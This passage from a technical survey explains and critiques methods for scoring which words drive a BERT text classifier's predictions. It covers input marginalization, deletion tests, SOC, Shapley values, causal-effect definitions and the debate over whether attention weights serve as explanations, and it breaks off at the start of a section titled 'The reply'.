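The result for neutral words is consistent with [PAD] inflating the scores of commas and function words, but it is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Many neutral words are easy to predict from their surroundings, and input marginalization gives such words low scores almost automatically, as the arithmetic below shows, even if the classifier relies on them.

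### Each deletion test favours its own kind of removal

Pham and colleagues reproduced the result of the main test and then added two things that the original comparison lacked. One was plain deletion, both as a way of scoring words and as a way of removing them in the test. The other was a second dataset, e-SNLI. The table gives the areas under the curve, where lower is better:

| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
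|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, top words replaced by BERT | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, top words deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, top words replaced by BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, top words deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

Input marginalization performs best whenever the test replaces words. Whenever the test deletes words, deletion scores perform best and input marginalization performs worst. The same two methods performed best when RoBERTa supplied the replacements on SST-2.

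Predictable words explain part of the pattern. If a method ranks "hot" first in a caption about hot air balloons, a test that replaces words will almost always put "hot" back, so the probability doesn't change and the method scores worse. Input marginalization ranks such words low and avoids this penalty. A test that deletes words removes "hot" entirely, and a method that ranked it low may miss a real drop in probability. Neither test can therefore establish which method is better. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, since they also have to remove words in some particular way.

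The same problem arises in later work on language models that generate text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that tests of attribution methods gave consistent results across different generators of natural replacement text, while other ways of replacing tokens lacked this consistency. This favours natural replacements, although generators that all tend to choose predictable words could give consistent but biased results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests may penalize methods unfairly when their scores cause the test to remove different amounts of information, and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

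### Tests without deletion curves

Pham and colleagues went on to compare input marginalization with plain deletion in ways that don't depend on a deletion curve. One was ROAR, which retrains the classifier after removing the top-scoring words. They used two versions, deleting the words or letting BERT replace them, and trained five classifiers for each setting. Accuracy on SST-2 started at 92.6%, and a lower figure means that the method found more informative words:

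| Words removed | Deletion scores | Input marginalization | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.6 | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.9 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.9 | 66.5 | 85.6 |
| 10%, replaced | 76.8 | 77.4 | 89.4 |
| 20%, replaced | 72.0 | 71.6 | 88.2 |
| 30%, replaced | 67.6 | 67.7 | 85.2 |

Both methods do far better than chance and perform almost equally well. Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037), and one such result in six comparisons could easily be luck. One method therefore needs hundreds of times as many runs as the other for no clear improvement.

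Deletion's advantage was clearer in comparisons with human highlights. Pham and colleagues set negative scores to zero, turned the rest into highlights using the best threshold for each method, and compared them with words people had marked. On SST, deletion had an F1 score of 0.534 and input marginalization 0.519. On e-SNLI, the scores were 0.544 and 0.524 for words that at least two annotators had marked, and 0.521 and 0.457 for words that three had marked. On MultiRC, which has long paragraphs, deletion scored 0.232 and input marginalization 0.093.

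Agreement with people measures plausibility, so these figures don't show that deletion is more faithful to the classifier. The MultiRC figure also deserves less weight because its annotators marked whole sentences, and a method that gives "of" and "the" scores near zero will miss much of every marked sentence. On SST, input marginalization had higher precision than deletion (0.513 against 0.476) but lower recall.

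The last comparison randomized the weights of the classifier's output layer. On SST-2, 71.4% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62.3% of the scores from input marginalization. On e-SNLI the figures were 56.1% and 49.6%. Deletion scores also changed about 1.5 times as much on average. This counts against input marginalization, although the results varied widely.

To save time, Pham and colleagues averaged over BERT's ten most likely candidates and used no cut-off, which slightly weakens all of these comparisons. They show that this hardly changes the deletion results (0.4783 with the original procedure and 0.4732 with theirs), but the individual scores of the two versions correlate at only 0.72 on average. The retraining, highlighting and randomization results therefore describe a faster variant of the method that Kim and colleagues proposed.

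On the whole, there is no good evidence that input marginalization beats deleting a word, and some evidence that it does worse.

### Where natural replacements help

The reason may be that deleting one word does little damage to begin with. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost on altered texts:

| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
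| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting a token lowers accuracy by at most 1.3 points more than replacing it, so the strangeness of the shortened text can't be reducing accuracy much. But accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. In the comma example, the probability of the positive label fell by nine points while the label stayed the same. An error of that kind is enough to distort a word's score without appearing in the table.

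LIME removes about half the words in its average sample, so natural replacements have more to repair. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill every gap in LIME's samples with the most likely word, then compared the new scores with ordinary LIME scores in nine retraining tests. The tests combined three ways of altering the texts with three amounts of removal. Lower accuracy is better in these tests, and the version with BERT had lower accuracy in all nine, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. When the test deleted 20% of the words, for example, retrained classifiers reached 75.3% accuracy with ordinary LIME and 72.2% with BERT's replacements.

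Part of the gain may come from milder alterations rather than more natural text. BERT sometimes restores the original word, so its samples differ less from the original text than LIME's do. Agreement with human highlights didn't improve (F1 was 0.557, against 0.568 for ordinary LIME).

Hase and colleagues found that classifiers were much less accurate when they averaged over likely replacements than when they masked the missing words. This finding seems to conflict with the previous one because replacements serve different purposes in the two studies. If BERT replaces "dull" with "great", the classifier will often misclassify the review, which lowers its accuracy. The same error is useful to LIME because it shows that "dull" mattered.

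A recent successor hands the gaps to a much larger model. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 altered versions of each text for a BERT classifier. Half of the versions should keep the label and half should change it. For the second half, the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, since a language model otherwise tends to replace "terrible" with "poor", which is fluent and leaves the label alone. The measure of success was whether words that people had marked ranked above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one:

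| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain (toxic posts) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME's figures for the last two datasets are so far below chance that they probably have a cause besides broken text, such as scores with the wrong sign. The comparison with partition SHAP is more informative, and LIME-LLM still clearly does better. The test used only 50 texts per dataset, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. A more basic concern is that the procedure concentrates its masks on words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. Some of the agreement with people may therefore reflect what a large language model has learned about sentiment rather than how the BERT classifier behaves.

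### How low must a predictable word score?

Pham and colleagues' most serious criticism is that words BERT can predict always get a score near zero, however important they are to the classifier. They argue that the method would therefore be unfaithful even with a perfect language model.

The argument is easy to follow on the probability scale. Let $\ell$ be the likelihood of the original word, and $g$ the classifier's average probability over all the other candidates. The average over all candidates is then $m = \ell f(x) + (1-\ell)g$, so

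$$f(x) - m = (1-\ell)\big(f(x) - g\big) \le 1-\ell.$$

The original word is one of its own replacements, so the more likely BERT considers it, the smaller the largest possible difference. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979. The word's score, measured as a difference in probability, therefore can't exceed 0.021, even if every other replacement would turn the review negative. Pham and colleagues derive a typical ceiling of 0.19 from the average likelihood of BERT's correct guesses on e-SNLI, which is about 0.81. OLM scores words by difference in probability, so the ceiling applies to it in full.

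Input marginalization uses log-odds, however, and there the ceiling can be much higher. Suppose every alternative reverses the prediction completely, so that $g = 0$ and $m = \ell f(x)$. The score is then

$$a_{\max} = \log_2 \frac{1-\ell f(x)}{\ell\,\big(1-f(x)\big)}.$$

For a classifier with a confidence of 0.999 and a word with a likelihood of 0.979, this is $\log_2(0.021979/0.000979) \approx 4.5$. In one SST-2 sentence that the classifier labelled with similar confidence, the highest-scoring word, "intriguing", scored 5.0. So a word that BERT predicts with 98% probability could still score about as high as the strongest words in a review.

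The ceiling depends heavily on how sure the classifier is:

| Likelihood of the original word | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.99 | Confidence 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.979 ("stepping") | 0.28 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.9997 ("hot") | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Log-odds behave this way because they are sensitive to the probability of the wrong label. When confidence is 0.999, that probability is 0.001, and a 2% chance of a reversal multiplies it by more than 20.

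A predictable word therefore doesn't always score near zero under the method as Kim and colleagues defined it. It does if its alternatives change the output little, if the classifier isn't very confident, or if the word is as close to certain as "hot". The first condition probably holds quite often. BERT's next most likely alternatives to "stepping" are "rolling" and "casting", which don't make the review much less favourable. If the alternatives lower the probability only from 0.999 to 0.998, the score of "stepping" is 0.03. But in "There is absolutely no reason to see this film", BERT might well predict "no" with great confidence, and a rare alternative such as "every" would turn the review into praise, so the log-odds score of "no" could be large.

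The same arithmetic applies to the randomization examples, in which Pham and colleagues show that the scores for "hot" and "stepping" stayed near zero with three random output layers. A classifier with a random output layer will usually give probabilities far from 0 and 1, and at a probability of 0.5 the ceiling for "stepping" is 0.06. These scores could not have moved far from zero, so they are weak evidence about a trained classifier whose probability is close to 0 or 1. Leaving out rare candidates can also matter for such a classifier, because a few unlikely words that reverse the prediction can account for most of a score, and a list of ten candidates may not include them.

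One could avoid the ceiling by leaving the original word out of the average. On the probability scale, this divides the score by $1-\ell$. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates have practically no likelihood and would produce unnatural text again. That is a good objection for "hot", whose best alternative is "compressed" at 0.0001, but a weaker one for an adjective that BERT guesses with a likelihood of 0.6, where plenty of natural alternatives remain. Even then, near-synonyms would hide part of the effect, since replacing "dull" with "boring" changes little.

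### What the score is a measure of

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that averaging the classifier's output over possible replacements, weighted by their probability given the rest of the text, is the only way to remove words that is consistent with the laws of probability and a given distribution of texts. If the classifier's probabilities were correct and BERT's likelihoods matched the texts in question, the average $m$ would be the probability of the label given the context alone. The score would then be the word's effect beyond what its context implies.

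On this reading, a low score for "hot" is correct. Harbecke likewise says that words the language model predicts with very high probability add negligible information. Pham and colleagues call such low scores a flaw because they want to know which words the classifier used. A classifier could compute its whole answer from the word "fresh" in "a breath of fresh air", even though that word adds little to what the other words imply. Someone who asks why the classifier gave its answer usually wants to know which words it used, and the method can give a low score to a word the classifier relied on.

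The opposite error, giving credit to a word the classifier ignores, is less of a worry. If only that word varies, the classifier gives the same output for every candidate, so the word's score is exactly zero. *Explaining by Removing* warns that this kind of averaging can make a feature look important although the model doesn't use it, but that can happen when several words are missing at once. If "dull" is visible and the rest of the review is hidden, BERT will fill the gaps with more criticism, so "dull" gets credit even if the classifier responds only to "lifeless".

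Redundancy is as much of a problem for replacement as for deletion, since replacing "dull" in "dull and lifeless" leaves "lifeless" in place. A word can also score low because BERT put the same word back. The likelihood of the original word, which the procedure already computes, helps to distinguish this from other reasons for a low score. We can learn very little about the classifier from a low score when that likelihood is 0.98, but when it is 0.01 we can at least rule out that BERT put the word back.

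## Can a word's effect be separated from that of its neighbours?

Leave-one-out and input marginalization change a word but keep the rest of the text fixed, so their scores measure the word's effect only in that text. For example, "interesting" lowers the positive score after "not" but probably raises it in most other reviews. To measure a word's general effect on a classifier, researchers can keep the word, vary the words around it, and average its effect.

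### Context-independent importance

Jin and colleagues call this average context-independent importance. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's score for a label before the softmax, and $x \setminus p$ the text $x$ with the word or phrase $p$ removed. Then

$$\phi^g(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \;\big|\; p \subseteq x\big].$$

This is the leave-one-out score of $p$, averaged over all texts that contain it. The training texts could supply the average, but many words and nearly all long phrases occur in too few of them. Jin and colleagues therefore start from one text and have a language model write new neighbours for the word. If $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ words next to $p$, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of sampled replacements for them, the score becomes

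$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\big].$$

The algorithm that estimates this is called Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", replacing one neighbour on each side:

1. Hide "is" and "interesting", which leaves "The film", a gap, "very" and another gap.
2. Have the language model fill both gaps, and repeat this to get several new texts.
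3. Run the classifier on each new text.
4. Replace "very" with [PAD] in each new text, keep the new neighbours, and run the classifier again.
5. Average the differences between the two runs.

With some invented scores for the positive label, the result might look like this:

| Text | With "very" | With [PAD] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is very interesting (original) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
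| The film was very good | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The film looks very cheap | −2.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| The film is very funny | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| The film gets very dull | −3.1 | −2.4 | −0.7 |

In the original sentence, leave-one-out gives "very" a score of 0.6, as if it were praise. The average over the four sampled texts is −0.05, which is about right for a word that strengthens whatever follows it. Jin and colleagues replaced 10 neighbouring words and drew 20 samples in their experiments, so each word needed 40 classifier runs.

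### How well SOC does on BERT

Jin and colleagues compared the scores of single words with the weights of a linear model, which assigns every word one fixed number and ignores word order. For phrases, they compared the scores with people's sentiment ratings from SST-2. The table gives the correlations for BERT classifiers on SST-2, on Yelp reviews, and on TACRED, where the task is to identify relations such as a person's age or employer:

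| Method | SST-2, words | SST-2, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with [PAD] | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| The word or phrase alone as input | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Average over real training texts | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

SOC is well ahead of leave-one-out on both review datasets, but the design of the word test favours SOC. The test compares each word's score with its weight in a linear model. That weight is the same in every sentence, so a method is penalised for correctly giving "interesting" a negative score after "not". The phrase test is fairer in this respect because people rated whole phrases, although agreement with people measures how plausible the scores are, not how faithfully they describe the classifier.

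Averaging each word's leave-one-out scores over the 2,210 test sentences of SST-2 raised the correlation only to 0.29. Many words probably occur just once or twice in so few sentences. With the larger training set, the average over real texts did much better and slightly beat SOC on Yelp. This average did poorly on phrases, since long phrases rarely recur.

The simplest way to remove a word's context is to give the classifier the word alone, but that tests how the classifier handles fragments. Jin and colleagues showed this problem by training a recurrent network on ordinary reviews and on isolated words with the wrong labels. The network classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation for words given alone fell from 0.68 to −0.38, while the correlation for SOC stayed above 0.60. SOC therefore seems to measure a word's effect inside sentences, at least in that network.

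### What still depends on the context

The language model samples new neighbours conditional on the word, so those it samples for "dull" tend to be critical too. If the sampled text is "dull and tedious", removing "dull" changes the classifier's output little. Redundancy can therefore lower a SOC score just as it lowers a leave-one-out score. The average covers the neighbours the word usually has, which is a narrower range than all the neighbours it could have.

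Words outside the window stay the same in every sample. If a long review has ten other complaints outside it, the measured effect of "dull" may be small. Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the leave-one-out step with Shapley values in such cases.

SOC also inherits the problem with [PAD], and drawing more samples won't cancel the error. Jin and colleagues mention sampling a replacement for the word itself as well, but found no evidence that this helps.

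A context-independent score is also unsuitable for explaining a single decision. If "very" changed the classification of one review, its average score of about zero would not show that. The score is better suited to finding a classifier's general tendencies, such as treating the name of a group as a sign of hate.

### Classifiers that overreact to group names

Kennedy and colleagues used SOC to look for this pattern in their BERT classifier for Gab posts. They ranked words by their average score over the test posts. The top 20 were mostly slurs but also included "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim".

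They then trained new classifiers with a penalty on the SOC scores of group names. If $L'$ is the ordinary training loss and $S$ the list of 25 names, training minimizes

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, they used only 5 samples and 5 neighbouring words during training. One pass through the data still took about 20 minutes, compared with 5 for plain BERT. They also tried the same penalty on leave-one-out scores.

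Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments with the original code. The table gives the F1 score on Gab posts and the accuracy on *New York Times* articles, which contain group names but supposedly no hate speech:

| Training | Gab F1 | *Times* accuracy | Gab F1, repeated | *Times* accuracy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
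| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on leave-one-out, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

The last row is the strongest evidence for SOC. With the stronger penalty, the classifier did as well on the *Times* articles as one that never saw the names, and scored 3.3 points higher in F1 on Gab. This is probably because the SOC penalty acts on a name's average effect. A name can still count towards hate in one setting and against it in another as long as its effects roughly cancel, whereas the leave-one-out penalty pushes the effect towards zero in every post.

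The evidence is less solid than it looks in the table. F1 varied by about 3 points between training runs, which is more than most of the differences between SOC and plain BERT. Purohit and colleagues didn't report results for the stronger penalty on Gab, but they did test it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Kennedy and colleagues had found that it raised *Times* accuracy there from 92.3% to 95.4%. When Purohit and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%.

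After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the SOC ranking and "poisoned" rose 357. The *Times* accuracy is better evidence that the classifier changed than the fall of "muslim", because the penalty targets the SOC score itself. The scores of individual words also look noisy. "Nitrous" was in the top 20 before the penalty, and "stayed" rose 5,606 places to enter the top 20 afterwards.

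The method needs a list of group names in advance. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) avoids this by penalizing the attention pattern of every token.

Another approach addresses the problem that the sampled neighbours fit the word. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* defines a word's sufficiency as, roughly, the share of texts that the classifier still labels hateful when the word stays and other words change. (*ERASER* uses the same name for a different measure.) The replacements come from a version of GPT-2 trained only on harmless posts, because a model trained on all posts might generate hateful text around "Muslims", which the classifier would be right to flag.

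The study computed sufficiency on openly hateful sentences and checked it against harmless ones such as "I love" followed by a group name. For one of its six BERT classifiers, the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 0.81 and that of "women" was 0.29. This classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and 2% of those about women. Of the 12 combinations of classifier and group, the five with the highest sufficiency also had the five highest false alarm rates. The sample is small, but this is a rare case of a word score predicting errors on other texts.

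### Sharing credit between words

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the joint effect of several words among them. Start with the text without those words, add them back one at a time, and credit each word with the change it causes. The Shapley value is a word's average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the words in $S$ are present, and there are $d$ words in total,

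$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

In "The film is dull and lifeless", the probability of a negative label was 0.98 with both adjectives, 0.95 with either one alone, and 0.40 with neither. Restoring "dull" first raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.95, so the word is credited with 0.55. Restoring it second raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.98, so it is credited with only 0.03. The average over the two orders is 0.29, and "lifeless" gets the same. Leave-one-out gave each word only 0.03 because the other adjective was still in the sentence.

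This split is fair in two ways. Words that play the same role get the same credit, and the credits add up to the joint effect of 0.58. But quite different classifiers can produce the same pair of scores. The table compares the example with two other invented cases:

| How the words work | Neither | One of them | Both | Shapley value of each | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −0.52 |
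| Their effects add up | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Only the pair has an effect | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The surplus is the joint effect minus the sum of each word's effect without the other. It distinguishes the three cases, which the Shapley values can't do. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of difference, computed from context-independent scores, to show how words combine into phrases.

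Averaging can also hide a change of sign. With the probabilities used earlier for "The film is not interesting", restoring "interesting" before "not" adds 0.45, while restoring it after "not" subtracts 0.25. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.10.

The hate-speech study of sufficiency applied SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, to two real classifiers. "Muslims" had nearly the same average SHAP score in both, 0.39 and 0.37, but the first classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the second flagged 22%. Their sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflected this difference.

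Shapley values don't avoid the problems of removing words, either. Sarpong and Commey distinguish several ways to represent an absent word: with a fixed stand-in, with a replacement drawn without regard to the visible words, or with one drawn to fit them. The last two give the same values only if the words are independent, and words in a sentence aren't. When all the words take part, the texts used in the calculation lack about half of them on average, and software can try only a sample of the combinations, as with LIME.

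### Natural and isolated effects

A more basic question is whether a word's effect should include the effects of the words that usually appear with it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) study this question for effects on readers in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. Suppose someone wants to know how humour in film scripts affects an audience. Funny scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so comparing them with other scripts measures the natural effect, which combines the effect of humour with that of whatever usually accompanies it. The isolated effect is that of humour alone.

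To define it, split a text $X$ into the attribute $a(X)$, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and everything else, $a^c(X)$. Let $Y(a, a^c)$ be a reader's reaction to a text with those two parts. The isolated effect is

$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{Y}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P^*}\big[Y(1, a^c) - Y(0, a^c)\big]\Big].$$

$P^*$ is a single distribution for the rest of the text, used both with and without the attribute. For a natural effect, the rest of the text instead follows its own distribution in each case.

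A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be, with a classifier's negative probability as the outcome. Reviews are either harsh or friendly apart from the word "dull":

| Rest of the review | With "dull" | Without "dull" | Share of reviews with "dull" | Share of reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.95 | 0.90 | 80% | 40% |
| Friendly | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20% | 60% |

The average predicted probability of a negative label is 0.86 for reviews with "dull" and 0.42 for those without it, so the natural effect is 0.44. If 80% of the reviews in both groups are harsh, the difference falls to 0.12. The other 0.32 arises because "dull" appears more often in harsh reviews.

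The isolated effect depends on the choice of $P^*$. It is 0.26 when 40% of the reviews are harsh, which is close to the overall mix if few reviews contain "dull". Lin and colleagues define one version of the effect for all texts and another for texts that have the attribute. Context-independent importance corresponds to the second. It averages over the contexts in which the word appears rather than using a single one, so it still depends on the distribution of those contexts.

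*Same Sentence, Different Construct* gives a real example of the distinction from tests of large language models. The models appeared to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than those about others. Most of this difference disappeared when the comparison used only sentences that were identical except for the group name. The difference had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which the test set contains for only some groups. For hateful sentences, a difference remained. Hy4 missed hate 8.3 percentage points more often in sentences about women than in the same sentences about other groups.

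The definition also applies to a classifier if the classifier's output replaces the reader's reaction. Much of the statistical work then becomes unnecessary. A reader normally sees only one version of a text, so Lin and colleagues have to estimate the reaction to the other version from different texts, but a researcher can run a classifier on both. Nothing outside the text affects the output, and there is no variation between readers to average over. The researcher still has to choose $P^*$ and decide what a text without the word looks like.

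### When the context determines the word

An isolated effect requires overlap, which means that the attribute could be either present or absent whatever the rest of the text is like:

$$0 < P\big(a(X) = 1 \mid a^c(X)\big) < 1.$$

A word violates this condition when its context fully determines it. If every text with certain surroundings contains the word, the probability is 1, and no text with the same surroundings lacks the word and could serve as a comparison. The data then can't separate the word's effect from that of its surroundings.

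Near-violations also cause problems. One part of the estimate by Lin and colleagues weights each text by one over the probability of the version that occurred. BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in the caption about hot air balloons. If that were the true probability, a caption with the same surroundings but a different word would get a weight of about 3,300, so a single odd caption could determine the result.

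With a classifier, the calculation doesn't break down in this way, because a researcher can still replace "hot" and run the classifier on the new text. But people almost never write such text, so the lack of overlap becomes the out-of-distribution problem.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, look for a way around the condition. They ask, for example, how politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply to an email. The full text of an email determines whether it is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. They therefore discard the parts of the text that reveal the politeness but don't otherwise affect the reply. They train a version of BERT to predict two outcomes for each email, one assuming it is polite and one assuming it is rude, and use only these two numbers to describe the rest of the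 text. Emails with the same two numbers can then differ in politeness.

This works only if the discarded parts don't otherwise affect the classifier's output. In "a breath of fresh air", the words that make "fresh" predictable are also part of the praise. Discarding them would change what the classifier responds to, and keeping them leaves almost no alternatives to "fresh". Gui and Veitch still have to assume overlap for the parts they keep.

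### Fidelity against overlap

Lin and colleagues describe the general form of this conflict. Nobody can describe the rest of a text completely, so an estimate has to use a summary of it, such as a list of topics or a vector from BERT. Let $g$ be the reaction predicted from the attribute and the summary, and $\gamma$ the weight of a text. Two numbers then measure how good the summary is, and smaller is better for both:

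$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g)^2\big], \qquad \nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^2\big].$$

The error from leaving information out of the summary is at most $\sigma\nu C_Y C_D$. Here $\sigma$ measures fidelity, or how well the summary predicts the reaction, and $\nu$ measures overlap. The researcher sets $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to reflect how much the missing information might matter. A more detailed summary predicts reactions better, but it also makes it easier to tell whether the attribute is present, which produces extreme weights.

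Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, for which they knew the true effects. As they increased the number of language categories in the summary from two to nine, fidelity improved and overlap got worse, as expected, and the estimates came closer to the truth. A second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared the estimates with a clinical trial. One detailed sentence vector had far worse overlap than the other summaries, and compressing it to 200 numbers moved the estimate into the range of the trial's result. But all the confidence intervals included zero, so this test doesn't show which summary is best.

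A researcher who runs the classifier directly needs no summary, but faces a similar choice about how much of the text to hold fixed. Input marginalization fixes everything except the word being measured, so its score applies to exactly that text. However, when the rest of the text makes the word easy to predict, the method has few plausible replacements to compare it with. Letting the neighbouring words vary too allows more replacements, but the score then describes the original text less exactly.

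### Repeated evidence in longer prompts

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for text that repeats itself. It concerns autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, and it applies to whole units of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage. Their method, RISE, scores a unit $C_i$ by how much information it provides about the model's output $T$ beyond what all the other units provide:

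$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\, T \mid C_{\setminus j}) + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with directions to a café. If two people say to turn left, a good explanation of the turn should credit the first and give almost nothing to the second, who repeated the advice. The paper's own formula can't distinguish the original from the copy, and the paper proves that two exact duplicates both score zero. Because the scores are divided by their total, the credit then goes to other units, which may have had very little influence.

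RISE thus has the same blind spot as leave-one-out, and one of the paper's experiments with GPT-2 supports this. The two methods had identical averages and spreads on both measures in that test. In another test, which measured how much a method splits credit between duplicates, RISE scored 0.50 and attention 0.29 (lower is better), although the text presents RISE as the method that avoids such splitting.

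A unit that the rest of the prompt fully determines also scores zero, because it adds no information. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, such a unit violates overlap, and its isolated effect can't be estimated. Readers can easily mistake the zero for evidence that the model ignored the unit. If a prompt contains a decisive instruction twice, Shapley values split the credit equally between the two copies, while RISE gives neither copy any credit.

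## Does attention show which words decide the prediction?

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the words with the highest attention weights are the ones that decide the label. Each weight measures how much one position draws on another. The classifier computes the weights anyway, so colouring the words of a review by weight takes a single run and leaves the text intact. Attention weights therefore seem to avoid the problems of deleting and replacing words.

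### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on networks simpler than BERT. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer receives only the weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

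If attention explains predictions anywhere, it should do so here, because there is one set of weights and it comes just before the output.

Jain and Wallace expected two things of a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To check the first, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges in the table cover the different labels:

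| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |

In a recurrent network, an attention weight belongs to a position, and the vector at that position also contains information about other words. The last column comes from a network in which each vector depends only on its own word. Agreement is much better there, so this mixing of information probably causes much of the disagreement.

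A low correlation between two rankings doesn't show which one is wrong, and Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. But those two measures usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing the attention weights, while leaving the word vectors alone, changes the prediction. It shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. It also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For example, the network gave a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006, and the search found weights that favoured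 "was" and gave the same prediction. The search also found very different weights for many other texts. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in medical records, where a few telling words mark the positive cases and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading. The experiment shows that the prediction doesn't depend on where the attention falls, but not that "waste" was unimportant. If the vector at "was" contains information about "waste", both sets of weights may pass the same evidence to the output layer.

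### The reply

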